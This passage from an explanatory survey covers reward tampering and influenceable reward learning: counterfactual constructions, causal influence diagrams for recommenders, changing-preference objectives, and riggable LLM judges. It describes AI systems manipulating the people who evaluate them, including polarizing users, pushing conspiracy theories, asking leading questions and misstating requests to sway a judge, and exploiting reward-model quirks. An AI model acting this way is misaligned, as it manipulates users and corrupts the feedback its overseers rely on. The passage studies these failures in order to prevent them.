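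Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent's instructions are to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, and the agent can write its own. If the instructions refer instead to the reward someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

The general method, the *counterfactual construction*, starts by choosing a default policy $\pi_0$. The correct reward function in each environment is then the one that this policy would have led to:

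$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

The agent's own policy doesn't appear on the right, so its actions can reveal the reward function but can't change it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the agent can ask a parent whether the correct career is banker or doctor. Money, worth 10 if the career is banker, is one step from the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 if it is doctor, is one step the other way. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the father is closer than the mother. An ordinary agent gives each career half the weight until it has asked a parent. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct career is whatever she would say. The true rewards in the table are based on that career.

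| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, unknown | Asks the father, follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

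In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a detour to ask a question whose answer is already certain. In the second, it avoids asking, because the answer "doctor" would reduce the value of the money from half of 10 to zero.

This protection has drawbacks. The developer has to choose the default policy, which determines whose answer counts. If the father understood the child better, the counterfactual agent would follow the wrong parent. The agent must also estimate what would have happened under a policy that nobody ran. And the developer must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" in advance. Letting people correct the learning process while the agent runs would help with the definitions, but Armstrong and colleagues expect it to make almost any process riggable again.

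### Scoring against the user's original opinions

A recommender system can change its users' opinions to get more clicks. *Agent Incentives* (2021) analyzes this with a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special nodes mark the agent's decision and its reward. The decision is which posts to show, and the reward is the number of clicks. One path runs from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to the clicks.

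Let $U$ be the reward and $X$ another variable, such as the influenced opinions. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the reward the agent would get if $X$ developed as though it had made decision $d$, while its actual decision stayed the same. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$ if, under every optimal policy,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

for some $d$, given what the agent observes. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to the reward.

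Suppose that users click on 30 percent of calm posts and 20 percent of angry ones, but that after one angry post they click on 60 percent of angry posts and still 30 percent of calm ones. The table shows the resulting expected clicks for a recommender that chooses two posts at once.

| Reward | Two calm posts | Two angry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
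| Clicks predicted by a model of past users, half of whom had already seen an angry post | 0.6 | 0.8 |

When the reward is actual clicks, the recommender shows angry posts. The two angry posts would earn only 0.4 if the user's opinions developed as though the posts had been calm, so the recommender has an incentive to control opinions. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, and calm posts earn more than angry ones.

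The last row shows when the remedy fails. A model of past users has learned that angry posts get more clicks, partly because earlier angry posts had changed those users. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) suggests training the model on users who saw only one post each, or assuming that one post doesn't affect clicks on another. A reward model trained on chat logs faces the same problem if earlier chatbots had influenced the users in those logs.

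The diagram can't show whether this condition holds. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if the click model comes from past data, a change in how users react to posts changes the model, and through it the recommender's policy. The paper's diagrams therefore include the mechanism behind each variable. The original analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agent's decision rule depends on another mechanism.

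A correct diagram can only rule out an incentive, not prove that one exists. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explains that an arrow means one thing may affect another, not that it does. Simulations can show whether an agent learns to use a path in the diagram. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) applied the theory to media recommendation. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), its simulated recommender learned to polarize users early so that later recommendations catering to the polarized views would succeed more consistently.

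An agent can still influence a standard after its incentive to do so is removed. In another simulation, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) found that removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences. But preferences still drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happens whenever a recommender predicts their interests accurately. Similarly, the judges in Zhu and colleagues' self-rewarding models drifted even though training didn't directly reward leniency.

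### When the user's own standard changes

Scoring against original opinions assumes that those are the opinions to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, the reward function $R_\theta$ depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the AI's action $a_t$ can change along with the situation $s_t$:

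$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. Bob initially rates doing nothing at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a believer and rates seeing another at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the AI then does nothing, he returns to his original views.

An AI that always shows Bob theories earns $-100 + 4 \times 100 = 300$ over five steps if he rates each step as it happens, compared with 50 for doing nothing. Rated by his original views, the same five steps earn −500. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose reward function scores each step.

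| Objective | Reward function that scores a step | Best choice for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His at that step | Always show theories |
| Final reward | His at the end | Always show theories |
| Initial reward | His at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | The one he would have had without the AI | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | His at that step, but the AI may not alter how his views develop | Do nothing |
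| Myopic reward | His at that step, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | One that the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every one he could come to have must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Do nothing |

Under real-time reward, influence lowers reward at first and raises it later. Showing theories yields less total reward than doing nothing over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30). A shorter planning horizon prevents this particular influence, but it can encourage other kinds. For example, a myopic recommender chooses clickbait because the user's disappointment comes later.

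Maximizing Bob's initial reward seems safe, but it would have kept him a believer if he had started as one. It can also change people. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that maximizes his initial reward encourages him anyway, and he ends up rating every step of his new life at −10. The natural-shifts and myopic objectives lead to the same outcome, as does a privileged reward based on his original ambition.

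Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the AI leaves both Bob and Derek alone, but these objectives also rule out much useful influence. In most of the examples, the constrained objective allows only inaction. ParetoUD allows influence that every possible later self would accept. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor's present self and both future selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career.

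Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a better formula could avoid these problems. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she is active she is glad of the nudges. Her example has the same numbers as Bob's, so anyone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone needs a reason that isn't in the numbers. Carroll and colleagues agree that the numbers may leave out something important, such as how much each person values making up their own mind, but they doubt that anyone could collect all such information.

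A single reward function that treats the person's state of mind as part of the situation doesn't avoid the choice either. The most natural version scores each step by the person's current views, which is real-time reward.

The objective that a chatbot's training resembles depends on when people give feedback. Carroll and colleagues compare summing ratings given after every reply in a conversation to real-time reward, and using a single rating at the end to final reward. Training on long simulated conversations with a reward model of the user's initial preferences resembles initial reward. Ordinary RLHF on single replies is myopic if a reply counts as one step. If each token counts as a step, it is closer to final reward, because the labeler judges the reply after reading it, when any flattery has already had its effect. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, such as that the prompt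 reveals the person's state of mind.

### What a language model can reach

The definitions also help classify the evaluators of language models. The classification in the table below is inferred from the definitions and does not appear in any of these papers.

| Evaluation | What the policy can reach | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed single-turn query, with a standard that depends only on the query | Only its own answer | Uninfluenceable |
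| Judge that reads the query and answer together | What the judge takes the request or its solution to be | Riggable |
| Rubric fixed in advance | The judge's reading of each criterion, but not the list | Uninfluenceable list, riggable reading |
| Rubric generated from the answer | The list of criteria and the judge's reading of them | Riggable |
| Multi-turn conversation | Later prompts, with their offsets, and the user's preferences | Riggable in most cases |

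A standard that the policy can't influence can still be a bad one. If a reward model adds two points for bullet points on every query, the policy can't change that rule but can very easily exploit it by using bullet points in every answer.

The theory closely fits a judge that reads the query and answer together. Such a judge weighs the possible requests much as the child weighs two careers. In the egg example, the ten-minute answer led by $4w - 2$ points, where $w$ is the judge's probability that the user wanted a hard-boiled egg. Suppose $w$ is 0.1, and a line in the answer that misstates the request raises it to 0.8. The ten-minute answer then goes from trailing by 1.6 points to leading by 1.2. The policy's own words have changed the average reward function, so the process is riggable.

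The counterfactual construction suggests having the judge interpret the request in a separate call that contains only the prompt. This amounts to using a default policy that writes nothing, so $w$ stays at 0.1 whatever the answer contains. The judge's interpretation must then also stay fixed while it grades. Fixing a rubric in advance partly achieves this, as does having the judge commit to its own solution before it sees the answer. The drawback is that the judge can no longer use an honest explanation in the answer, such as that the operator forbids certain advice, so it would need the same system prompt and background documents as the policy.

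In a conversation, the policy can ask the user, whose reply is evidence about the request, but the wording of the question can change the reply. Suppose the policy earns 3 points for advice on hard-boiled eggs and 1 point for advice on runny ones. If users asked a neutral question choose each kind half the time, the expected reward is 2. If "Hard-boiled, I assume?" gets the reply "yes" 80 percent of the time, the expected reward is 2.6. Training would favor the leading question, so the process is riggable. If users had firm preferences and stated them regardless of the wording, both questions would earn 2, and asking would only tell the policy what they wanted.

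People may often have no firm preference to find. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people are more likely to favor a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should govern how AI systems shape preferences over time, instead of treating preferences as fixed targets. Someone would still have to decide which influence is acceptable, which is the same difficulty Carroll and colleagues found with their objectives.

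The classification also depends on how we divide up a score. A frozen judge is a fixed function of the text it receives, so we could say its standard is poor but never changes. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from the resulting rewards alone whether the process behind them is riggable. The division still helps us choose a remedy. A separate call to interpret the query should help a judge that misreads requests, but not one that overrates bullet points.

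Other assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' theory fit language models less well. The theory's agents know the relevant probabilities and choose the best policy, while training a language model reinforces only behavior the model has already tried. In a short training run, the model may therefore never learn to rig its evaluator, even if the evaluator is riggable. The theory also concerns agents that learn their reward function while acting, whereas in ordinary RLHF the reward model is finished before the policy starts training. Everitt and colleagues likewise model agents that learn during deployment, but expect many of their results to carry over to offline training in some form. Self-rewarding training and repeated retraining on user feedback are closer to what the theory describes.

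Carroll and colleagues also measure an AI's influence by comparing it with an AI that does nothing. A chatbot has no obvious way to do nothing, because even a refusal affects the user. A developer could score the whole conversation against what the user wanted before the first reply, which the policy can't influence. Training would then no longer reward leading questions. But suppose a user asks how to hard-boil an egg and then learns from the chatbot that the recipe needs a soft yolk. The user has a good reason to change the request, and this training would penalize the policy for helping with the new one.
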